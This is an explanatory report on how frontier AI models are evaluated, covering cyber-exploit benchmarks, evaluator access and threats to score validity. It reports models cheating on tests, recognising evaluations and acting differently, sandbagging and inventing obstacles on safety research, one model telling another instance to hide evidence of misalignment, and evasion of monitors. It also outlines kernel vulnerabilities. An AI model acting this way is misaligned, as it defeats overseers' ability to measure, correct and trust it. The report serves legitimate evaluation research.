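Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview compares it with its predecessors several times. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 known flaws that a model has to reproduce from a short description, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%, with one attempt per flaw. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about three points on so many tasks, so Mythos Preview was clearly better. But Opus 4.6 was far from failing, since it reproduced two-thirds of the flaws and might reproduce many of the others on a second attempt. Anthropic later revised its score to 74%.

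The models differed more clearly in their ability to write exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into a working attack. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Both models worked on a test version of the browser without its sandbox and some other defences.

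The 181 successes are less independent than they look. In the formal version of the test, Anthropic gave each model 50 groups of crashes as starting points and ran it five times on each, for 250 attempts in all. Almost every successful attempt by Mythos Preview used the same two bugs, whichever group it started from. Mythos Preview could exploit four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, unreliably. When Anthropic removed the two bugs that Mythos Preview used most, the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 did better than before. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic's researchers think Sonnet had recognised those two bugs as the most promising but could not finish the exploits, and that without them it explored others it could handle. Some of its earlier failures were thus due to a poor choice of target.

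Carlini and colleagues also ran the models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, and graded the worst crash from 1 to 5. Mythos Preview reached level 5, complete control of the program's execution, on ten targets. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. If the models are compared at equal tokens, the difference at level 5 is very unlikely to be luck. But for the price of one pass with Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 could have made about five. Having no level 5 results in one pass is compatible with an average of up to three per pass, or 15 in five passes, so that result alone does not show that Mythos Preview is the better buy. However, such a high rate is implausible for Opus 4.6, because it reached even level 3 only once.

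### Small models and the same flaws

Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, replied within days. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he took flaws from Anthropic's announcement, extracted the relevant code and showed it to eight small or cheap models. All eight, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, found a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, where a function copies data from the network into a 128-byte space without checking that it fits.

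A flaw in OpenBSD, a related system known for its security, was harder. OpenBSD's network code checks the end of a range of data but not the start. If an attacker puts the start about two billion positions away, the arithmetic overflows and the code treats the start as both too low and too high. It then deletes the only entry in a list, tries to attach a new one to it, and crashes. One of the eight models worked out this whole sequence.

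A model that is shown the faulty function doesn't have to search for it. Mythos Preview had to find that function in an operating system, while Fort's models had to judge a few dozen lines. *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, an online discussion of the post, likens the second task to telling a needle from a single straw. The prompt can also reveal the central idea of the flaw, as it did for OpenBSD. Fort asked the models to consider what happens when sequence numbers wrap around, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester.

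Testing models only on vulnerable code also hides false alarms, because a model that calls all code vulnerable would get a perfect score. After a reader raised this, Fort gave six models both the faulty FreeBSD function and the repaired one, three times each. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty version, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version. At that rate, a search through 1,000 functions, one of them flawed, would produce about 666 false alarms. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because ordinary code looks less suspicious than a freshly repaired function, but even a 5% rate would produce about 50.

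Two other companies tested stronger public models on the same flaws. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) ran five models eight times each, first on the whole file and then on the faulty function alone. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the model divided the file into chunks, and a separate agent examined each one. Both companies tested two of the same models, and the table shows how often each of these reported the flaw correctly as its main finding.

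| What the model received | Model | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file (Semgrep) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Whole file (Semgrep) | GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| File in chunks chosen by the model (Vidoc Security) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| File in chunks chosen by the model (Vidoc Security) | GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Faulty function only (Semgrep) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
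| Faulty function only (Semgrep) | GPT-5.4 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Semgrep and Vidoc Security graded differently. For OpenBSD, the table counts only the Semgrep runs that explained all three parts of the flaw. When Opus 4.6 was given only the function, its other seven runs explained two parts. But grading can't explain the results when it was given the whole OpenBSD file. Opus 4.6 identified the wrong function in all eight of Semgrep's runs and found the flaw in all three of Vidoc Security's. Both companies tested the same model, so the scaffold is the most likely cause of the difference. Someone who had seen only Semgrep's result might have concluded that Opus 4.6 couldn't find the flaw.

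Anthropic had already announced where the flaw was, so Vidoc Security's staff chose the file to scan, though not the chunks. Scanning one file cost up to $30, so scanning all of the roughly 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the system, could cost about $1 million. None of these tests included Mythos Preview. It found the OpenBSD flaw in a series of 1,000 runs spread over many files. Carlini and colleagues don't say how often it succeeds when it starts with the right file, so eight runs might not have been enough for it either.

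### Searching everything cheaply

Fort then stopped using hand-picked code. In *System Over Model*, he describes a simple program that sends every file in the FreeBSD kernel to GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, and has the model review its own findings several times. The scan took ten hours and found real, unfixed bugs, including one that had probably been in the networking code for 26 years. This scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all the other tests cost less than $100 in total.

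For comparison, Anthropic's 1,000 runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000. The run that found the famous flaw cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. The $20,000 also paid for several dozen other findings. Fort's figure of $100 leaves out most of the cost of checking. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review, and he examined only the 30 to 40 highest-ranked, with help from coding assistants. When he tested his program on the file with Anthropic's FreeBSD flaw, six cheap or mid-priced models each found it in at least one of three runs. He doesn't claim that the program found the OpenBSD flaw.

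An independent researcher reran Fort's program on about 50 FreeBSD files, using two open-weight models that run on a single consumer graphics card. According to clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, both seemed to miss the flaw. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, had considered the flaw but ruled it out by citing a safety check that wasn't in the code. But Gemma found the flaw in all 17 repeat scans of that file, so its first miss was bad luck.

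The false alarms were harder to eliminate. Gemma's first scan reported 30 findings as valid, but only one was a real defect, and it wasn't the flaw the researcher was looking for. The whole experiment cost about $12 in computing, but checking the 30 findings would cost $3,000 if an expert spent an hour on each and charged $100 an hour, both hypothetical figures. The researcher then had the same model check whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. This step cut the list from 30 to five, and in a separate test it kept the FreeBSD flaw all five times.

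A working exploit is the best proof that a flaw is real, so a model that is good at writing exploits also makes its discoveries easier to check. Anthropic's scaffold also used a tool that detects memory errors as a program runs, and a final agent that discarded unimportant reports. Security contractors reviewed 198 reports and gave 89% of them exactly the same severity rating as the model. But Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects that nobody outside Anthropic knows the false-alarm rate before filtering, so outsiders can't tell whether the published examples are typical. All of these companies also have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells the model and AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc Security sell systems that can use other companies' models.

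### A jump in exploits, an unclear gain in discovery

By May 2026 many people doubted that Mythos Preview was special. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, had done about as well in AISI's tests. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that some of the disagreement was about different versions of the model. The early checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger, but several benchmarks were too close to saturation to show the difference.

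Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. The intervals overlap, so the index alone is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5.

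ExploitBench provides stronger evidence. In this test, models try to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that Mythos Preview gained full control with 16 to 18 of them and GPT-5.5 with one or two. Two equally good models would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 comparisons. GPT-5.5 was considerably cheaper to run, and the essay describes it as the better choice for most security work. GPT-6 Astra has since closed the gap on ExploitBench.

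Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws published in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Project Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Carlini and colleagues themselves write that Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery probably came more from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

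Results from individual projects are mixed. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. In Firefox, it found 271 of the 423 security flaws fixed in April. Neither result is a fair comparison, because other AI tools had already searched both programs and the maintainers had fixed the flaws those tools found. The last model to search is left with the flaws that are hardest to find, which makes it look worse than it is.

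A fairer test would give each model the same old version of a large program and, say, $20,000. At the listed prices, Opus 4.6 could make about 5,000 similar runs for the price of the 1,000 that Mythos Preview made. Experts would then count the distinct, serious flaws without knowing which model had written each report, and their pay would come out of the same $20,000. The program would need flaws that nobody had published before either model's training ended, since a model may remember a published one.

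### GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor

Irregular's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol comes closer to this standard. Both models attempted the same 226 FrontierCyber challenges, which target real phones, databases and networks with most of their normal defences in place. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look, so the test includes the search that Fort's first experiment left out.

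According to Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra therefore solved at least 52 challenges that Sol did not. Astra's success rate was 4.5 times Sol's on Easy challenges but only about twice Sol's on Medium and Hard ones.

Sol might still solve some of the 52 challenges if given more attempts. Irregular adds that Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper than Sol's, assuming both models cost the same per token. This comparison is a poor guide to the cost per success, which also includes failed runs and depends on each model's actual price. Astra's lead also varied with the type of task. On Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, its average success rate was 59%, against 27% for Sol, but on exercises in avoiding detection the two were nearly level, at 52% and 51%.

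Both models failed every Elite challenge, but they may still have some ability at that level. If the tier had 20 challenges, for example, and each model tried each one once, zero successes would be compatible with an average success rate of up to 14%. Unsolved tiers also don't always stay unsolved for long. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best models scored near zero on the hard tier of an older Irregular test until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn, although the scaffolds changed along with the models.

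## What can make the results wrong?

More attempts reduce the effect of luck on a score, but they can't correct a fault that affects every attempt. If a model refuses to answer a fifth of the questions, running the test a hundred times produces a precise score that is still too low. Such an underestimate can lead a developer to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. A score that is too high can lead the developer to withhold a model that would have done little harm, or lead customers to trust a model with work it can't do.

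### Scores that are too low

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how much refusals can affect a test score. One of its biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how needed to make a biological weapon. The older GPT-5.4 scored 65% when refusals and incomplete answers counted as wrong, and 83.8% when they counted as right. OpenAI's threshold for concern on this test is 80%, so whether GPT-5.4 exceeds it depends on how refusals and incomplete answers are counted.

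Neither figure is a good estimate. The gap between them means GPT-5.4 avoided about 19% of the questions, and it would probably have got some of those wrong. If it had done as well on them as on the rest, it would have scored about 80% (65 ÷ 81.2), almost exactly at the threshold. With only 60 questions, chance could also move the score by about ten points either way. Testing a version of the model that refuses less often would remove the guesswork about refusals, but the score would still be uncertain because there are so few questions.

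Some refusals are hard to spot because the model avoids the task without openly declining it. In a table of results, these "soft refusals" look the same as a lack of ability. *White Box Control at UK AISI* reports that a search of AISI's past test runs found some.

A weak scaffold or a token budget that is too small also lowers scores. Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in none of eight runs with one company's scaffold and in all three with another's. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound, since other prompts, further training, longer runs or a different scaffold might bring out more capability.

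An evaluator may also have tested a version of the model that is already out of date. AISI published its first results for Mythos Preview in April 2026. About a month later, it published better results for a newer checkpoint (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The model's name had not changed, so anyone still relying on the April results would have underestimated it.

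### Leaked answers and extra help

Scores are too high when a model has already seen the answers. Tests based on known software flaws are prone to this because descriptions of the flaws are public and can end up in a later model's training data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test with 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. To check whether models had already seen the bugs, Anthropic asked each model about them without showing it any code. Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed afterwards. The older Opus 4.5 recalled none.

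The researchers also asked about bugs they had made up. Sonnet 5 seemed to recall three of the real bugs, but it seemed to recall the invented ones about as often, so those three apparent recalls are poor evidence of a leak.

In the main test, the models had to find the bugs in the code. The table shows the nine bugs that no model had recalled and the other 12 separately.

| Bugs | Found by Opus 4.5 | Found by Mythos 5.2 |
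|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 5 (24%) | 15 (71%) |
| 12 that at least one model recalled | 4 (33%) | 10 (83%) |
| 9 that no model recalled | 1 (11%) | 5 (56%) |

Mythos 5.2 did worse on the nine bugs that no model had recalled, but memory may not be the only reason. Opus 4.5 also did worse on these nine, although it had recalled none of the 21 bugs, so the nine may be harder to find. Mythos 5.2 still found more of them than Opus 4.5, which suggests that its lead doesn't come only from memory. But with nine bugs, even a result of five to one could be luck.

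A model with internet access can look up an answer instead of remembering it. CAISI searched the records of its earlier tests and found that some models had looked up walkthroughs and answers for hacking exercises online.

The Anthropic experiment also shows how much a hint can raise a score. Each bug breaks a rule that the program should follow. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs when it reviewed the code and had to work out the rule itself, but 20 when the researchers told it the rule. An evaluator who accidentally left a hint like this in a task could nearly double the score. A configuration error in AISI's Zero Energy range also accidentally helped models by letting them reach internal systems from the start.

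Generous grading can have the same effect. HealthBench, the test of replies to medical conversations, tends to give higher scores to longer replies, so OpenAI subtracts points for length. On the hardest version, this correction lowered GPT-5's score from 41.6 to 34.7 out of 100 and GPT-5.1's from 41.4 to 25.4. GPT-5.1 lost more points because its replies were about 40% longer. A long reply may contain more useful information, so GPT-5.1 may have deserved some of the points it lost.

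### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating also raises scores, and it can be hard for evaluators to correct for afterwards. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested using the same scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer.

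METR normally counts these runs as failures. It also calculated what would happen if it dropped them or counted them as successes.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the first figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview. The last figure equals nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

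Sol's success rate on a single task can depend heavily on how METR counts cheating. METR usually runs each task six times. Suppose that on one long task Sol cheats in three runs and, in the other three, succeeds once and fails twice. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure (one in six), 33% if METR drops the runs with cheating (one in three) and 67% if cheating counts as success (four in six). If Sol cheats in all six runs, the rate is 0% if cheating counts as failure and 100% if it counts as success, and dropping those runs leaves no data.

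METR lost all its data in this way for several long tasks, which are the most informative ones for a strong model. Under METR's curve, with the steepness β set to 0.6 as in the earlier examples, a model with a horizon of 71 hours would fail a one-hour task two or three times in 100 runs, and a model with a horizon of 11,400 hours would probably not fail it at all. Short tasks therefore barely distinguish the two models. On a 16-hour task, the first model would fail about 22 times in 100 runs, while the second would still hardly ever fail.

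METR doesn't have enough long tasks, so it has to extrapolate from tasks that the model nearly always passes. Those data are compatible with almost any long horizon, so the confidence interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

Each treatment also has its own bias. Counting cheating as failure understates Sol's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success gives Sol credit for tasks it may be unable to do. Dropping the runs makes the horizon too long if a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, because most of the dropped runs would have been failures. Any successful cheating that METR failed to detect makes all three figures too high. METR adds that the scaffold's prompts and a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator could get a different horizon from the same tasks.

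METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. It concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. According to METR, OpenAI's required review of the text did not change these conclusions.

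This evidence is weaker than a successful test would have been. A trend is a poor guide to a model that departs from it, as Mythos Preview had done two months earlier, and the benchmark scores came from the developer. But METR only needed to rule out a very large jump in ability, and a jump of that size would probably have shown up in other benchmarks.

### How often models cheat

Other evaluators have the same problem. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. Every model that AISI checked tried to cheat at least some of the time, although nobody had prompted it to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for five models, based on 475 runs each:

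| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are attempts to cheat, and many of them may have failed. An AI monitor counted them and may have missed some, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. Staff also read the records behind AISI's published capability results, and to AISI's knowledge no model has cheated successfully in any of them. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheats, and attributes the differences largely to how developers train their models.

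Even if every attempt to cheat had worked, a cheating rate of 12.6% could have added at most 12.6 percentage points to Sol's average success rate. A time horizon is more sensitive to cheating because it can depend on a handful of long tasks. In METR's test, cheating affected every run on several of those long tasks.

Evaluators can't rely on a model to tell them whether it cheated. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described these attempts as wrong less than half the time. In some cases, the models may have misunderstood the rules. The chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, was also an unreliable way to detect cheating. Models often cheated without writing anything about it, and in some cases they considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Evaluators therefore have to check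 what the model did, which takes time when a run is long.

A broken task can make cheating more likely. AISI once set up a hacking task incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat until it set off a security alert. A model can score above zero on a task like this only by cheating.

METR finds it somewhat reassuring that Sol cheated so openly, because OpenAI noticed the behaviour and reported it. A future model with a much lower cheating rate could worry METR more, since it might have learned to avoid detection. If the rate falls, an evaluator needs other evidence to tell whether models are cheating less or hiding it better.

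### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model can learn this from the test environment. In April 2026, AISI reported on running an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that stronger models are better at noticing synthetic data, inconsistent replies from tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. Newer models may therefore recognise a test that older ones took for real use.

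A model's awareness that it is being tested threatens tests of behaviour more directly than tests of ability. A model that recognises a mathematics exam can hold back and score lower, but recognising the exam can't give it an ability it lacks. A behaviour test is meant to show what the model chooses to do, and that choice can change if the model believes nothing is at stake. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that recognises tests and is capable of deception could appear harmless in them and behave differently in use. Awareness has already influenced the results of behaviour tests on current models, according to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026).

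AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The figure alone doesn't show that the model believed it was being tested or behaved differently as a result, but it makes any difference in behavior hard to measure. In 1,000 runs, only about 40 would be free of such thoughts, and they would be a poor comparison group because their scenarios might be unusually realistic.

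Anthropic's own figure is 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, but it measures something narrower. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and an AI judge counted only the cases where awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. The model will behave worse in real use than in tests if awareness made it more careful, and better if awareness led it to treat the consequences as unreal.

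OpenAI found an example of the second pattern. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Each model wrote that it was being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of cases in real use.

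The model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered most. It succeeded 61% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, perhaps because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The study covers only six models, and its test cases only approximately match real ones. OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing models.

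Counting how often a model mentions a test can also mislead. Transformer reports that in Apollo Research's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Either Sol recognised fewer tests or it recognised them without mentioning it. OpenAI, however, found that on a set of evaluation tasks Sol reasoned more often than GPT-5.5 about how it would be graded, rewarded or monitored, which OpenAI calls metagaming. The two measures differ because a model can think about a grader in training as well as in a test. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had significant rates of both evaluation awareness and reasoning about grades, and did not always put either into words.

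One remedy is to make tests more like real use. OpenAI takes past conversations with an older model and has the new model write the next reply. Sol showed almost no metagaming in these simulations. Such simulations are harder to build for coding agents, because OpenAI also has to imitate the responses of the agent's tools. When Sol had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Anthropic used another approach with Mythos Preview, which was to alter the model's internal activity during a test.

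While test awareness remains common, bad behaviour in a test is better evidence than good behaviour. AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that awareness of the test explained this. It is less convincing to argue that a model did harm only because it thought the situation was simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) studied an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI test. In replications, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

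Behaviour tests can also miss problems because they cover only a limited number of situations. The tests OpenAI ran before using its long-running model internally missed behaviour that the company saw later.

### Sandbagging

Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. It is the main way evaluation awareness could distort a capability test, and the result would look like an ordinary failure. A developer might then conclude that a dangerous model was safe to release.

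AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* tested how well evaluators could detect sandbagging. One team prepared a set of models and trained some of them to underperform under certain conditions. A second team tried ten methods of identifying the sandbagging models and could not reliably tell them from the others.

Methods that relied only on the models' answers failed because the sandbaggers convincingly imitated a weaker model. Probes, which are simple detectors that use a model's internal activity, were more promising, but the first team's training could also make their results wrong. The most effective method was to train each model briefly on a single correct example of the task, which was enough to restore the sandbaggers' full performance. This training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

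That ambiguity matters less for a capability test. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do should use the higher score, whether the model had been holding back or just needed an example. AISI recommends this kind of training as a precaution for now.

*Auditing games for sandbagging*, a post about the same study, warns that ten models and one team of testers are too few to estimate detection rates. The researchers trained both kinds of sandbagging model from the same open-weight Llama model, so other sandbagging models might behave differently.

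Evidence of sandbagging outside such experiments is limited. AISI found soft refusals but no sandbagging when it searched its past test runs, though it looked only for overt signs. It is less clear whether a later case was sandbagging. OpenAI's researchers noticed that when GPT-6 Astra worked on safety research, it sometimes abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks described as either safety research or capability research. According to thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria under the safety description and about 16% under the capability description. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half.

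Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, wrote that they had no evidence of a strategy. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model treats these tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing openly. That would be closer to a soft refusal than to sandbagging. The distinction matters for judging the model's intentions, but the measured ability is too low in both cases. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag it. The researchers could still measure the problem without relying on the model's own account, by comparing results on matched tasks.

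A small fall in a score is much weaker evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests, and thezvi worries in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that evaluation awareness and sandbagging could be the reason. GPT-5.6 had also scored below GPT-5.5 on two biology tests, which OpenAI attributed to saturation and chance. On a test of 60 questions, chance alone could easily produce a drop of a few points.

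Training the model on a correct example could help distinguish these explanations, but only if evaluators have one. AISI's experiment used only tasks with clear right answers. For open-ended research, evaluators may not agree on what a correct answer looks like, and for an unsolved problem nobody has one.

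## What access do outside evaluators get, and how independent are they?

The developer decides which version of a model outside evaluators see, for how long, and what else they learn about it. The developer also decides whether they can train the model further. Without that permission, they can't use AISI's best remedy for sandbagging, which was to train the model on a correct example. These decisions limit what evaluators can conclude, and the contract may limit what they can publish.

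### From ordinary queries to model internals

The most basic access is sending the model prompts and reading its answers. With the normal safeguards on, this tests the product a customer would get. Evaluators also want a version without refusal training and a way to switch off the filters around the model, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, asks for both versions.

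Access to a model's raw chain of thought can change how evaluators interpret a good result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a sandbagging test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might block its release or cause the company to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered every question in the main test correctly, so an evaluator who saw only the answers would have found no cause for concern. But its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples and in none from the comparison condition, so it may have answered honestly because it suspected it was being tested.

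Fine-tuning lets evaluators train the model further on their own data, which can bring out abilities that prompts miss. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes this as grey-box access, between black-box access, where evaluators see only what the model writes, and white-box access, where they can examine everything inside it.

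Grey-box access can also include log-probabilities, which show how likely each possible next token is. If a model would give a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 tries, an evaluator who can only send queries needs about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. With log-probabilities, a single query would show the answer's 0.1% probability. Log-probabilities work best for short answers that the model gives without reasoning first. A cyberattack can succeed in many ways, so evaluators still have to run the whole attempt repeatedly.

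With white-box access, evaluators can read and alter the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. This lets them build probes for deception or sandbagging and search for behaviour that no prompt has triggered. Most of the evidence that this works comes from open-weight models. Charnock and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

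Evaluators also need information that they can't get from testing. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it asked OpenAI whether training had suppressed any relevant abilities, whether training had pushed the model to hide its reasoning, and whether staff knew of techniques that drastically improved performance. OpenAI's answers were reassuring, and METR assumed they were true without verifying them. Its conclusion that the model posed little risk therefore depends partly on those answers being accurate.

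### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels. Access Level 1 (AL1) is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
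| AL1 | Queries to checkpoints and to versions without refusal training; chain of thought; filters on or off | Sensitive topics in the training data, standing instructions and tools, broad statements about internal tests, description of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, control over how the model picks tokens, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | AL1 plus deployment settings and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Models with a significant jump in capability |
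| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, training towards a goal the evaluator defines, and direct access to the filters | AL2 plus the detailed make-up of the training data, scaffold design, and full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, especially if the release depends on the results |

The paper is inconsistent about how much time evaluators get at AL1. Its table lists at least 20 business days, but according to the text, they have too little time to rerun tests or design their own. The researchers match the levels to three standards in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation.

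A developer can mix levels, for instance by giving deep access to the model and little information about its training, but one cannot fully replace the other. A backdoor, hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, is very hard to find with queries even if the evaluator has the entire training dataset. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible, because they think it unlikely to pose significant security risks and expect existing technical and legal safeguards to handle any that remain. Companies had already given selected outsiders parts of AL2, including fine-tuning and log-probabilities.

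### What METR and AISI received

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI gave outside evaluators early checkpoints and some of its own test results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) adds that evaluators of hacking and biological risks tested the model with and without its safeguards. METR and Apollo Research could read its reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI reviewer found many cases of cheating in that reasoning. The review also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR gained further confidence from OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist", an earlier version of the questions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

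For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, which apparently had no guardrails. OpenAI also gave METR the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up the Codex scaffold and updated answers to questions about risk. This is roughly AL1 access to the model, because METR doesn't list fine-tuning or log-probabilities among what it received.

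OpenAI also told METR about incidents during its own use of Sol, including some in which the model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR would have been unlikely to learn this from its software tasks, whose scores were unreliable because Sol cheated. If a successor seemed better behaved, METR would still need deeper access to find out whether it had only learned to evade OpenAI's monitoring. METR considers it impossible to establish this in a traditional evaluation before release.

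METR also tested Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released it on 22 September 2026. Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5* reports that METR found a moderate improvement over Claude Fable 5.1, without a sudden jump, and thought the model was unlikely to fully automate AI research. On long tasks, it still had weaknesses that a human specialist would probably avoid. METR focused on abilities relevant to AI research and did not assess the model's general alignment.

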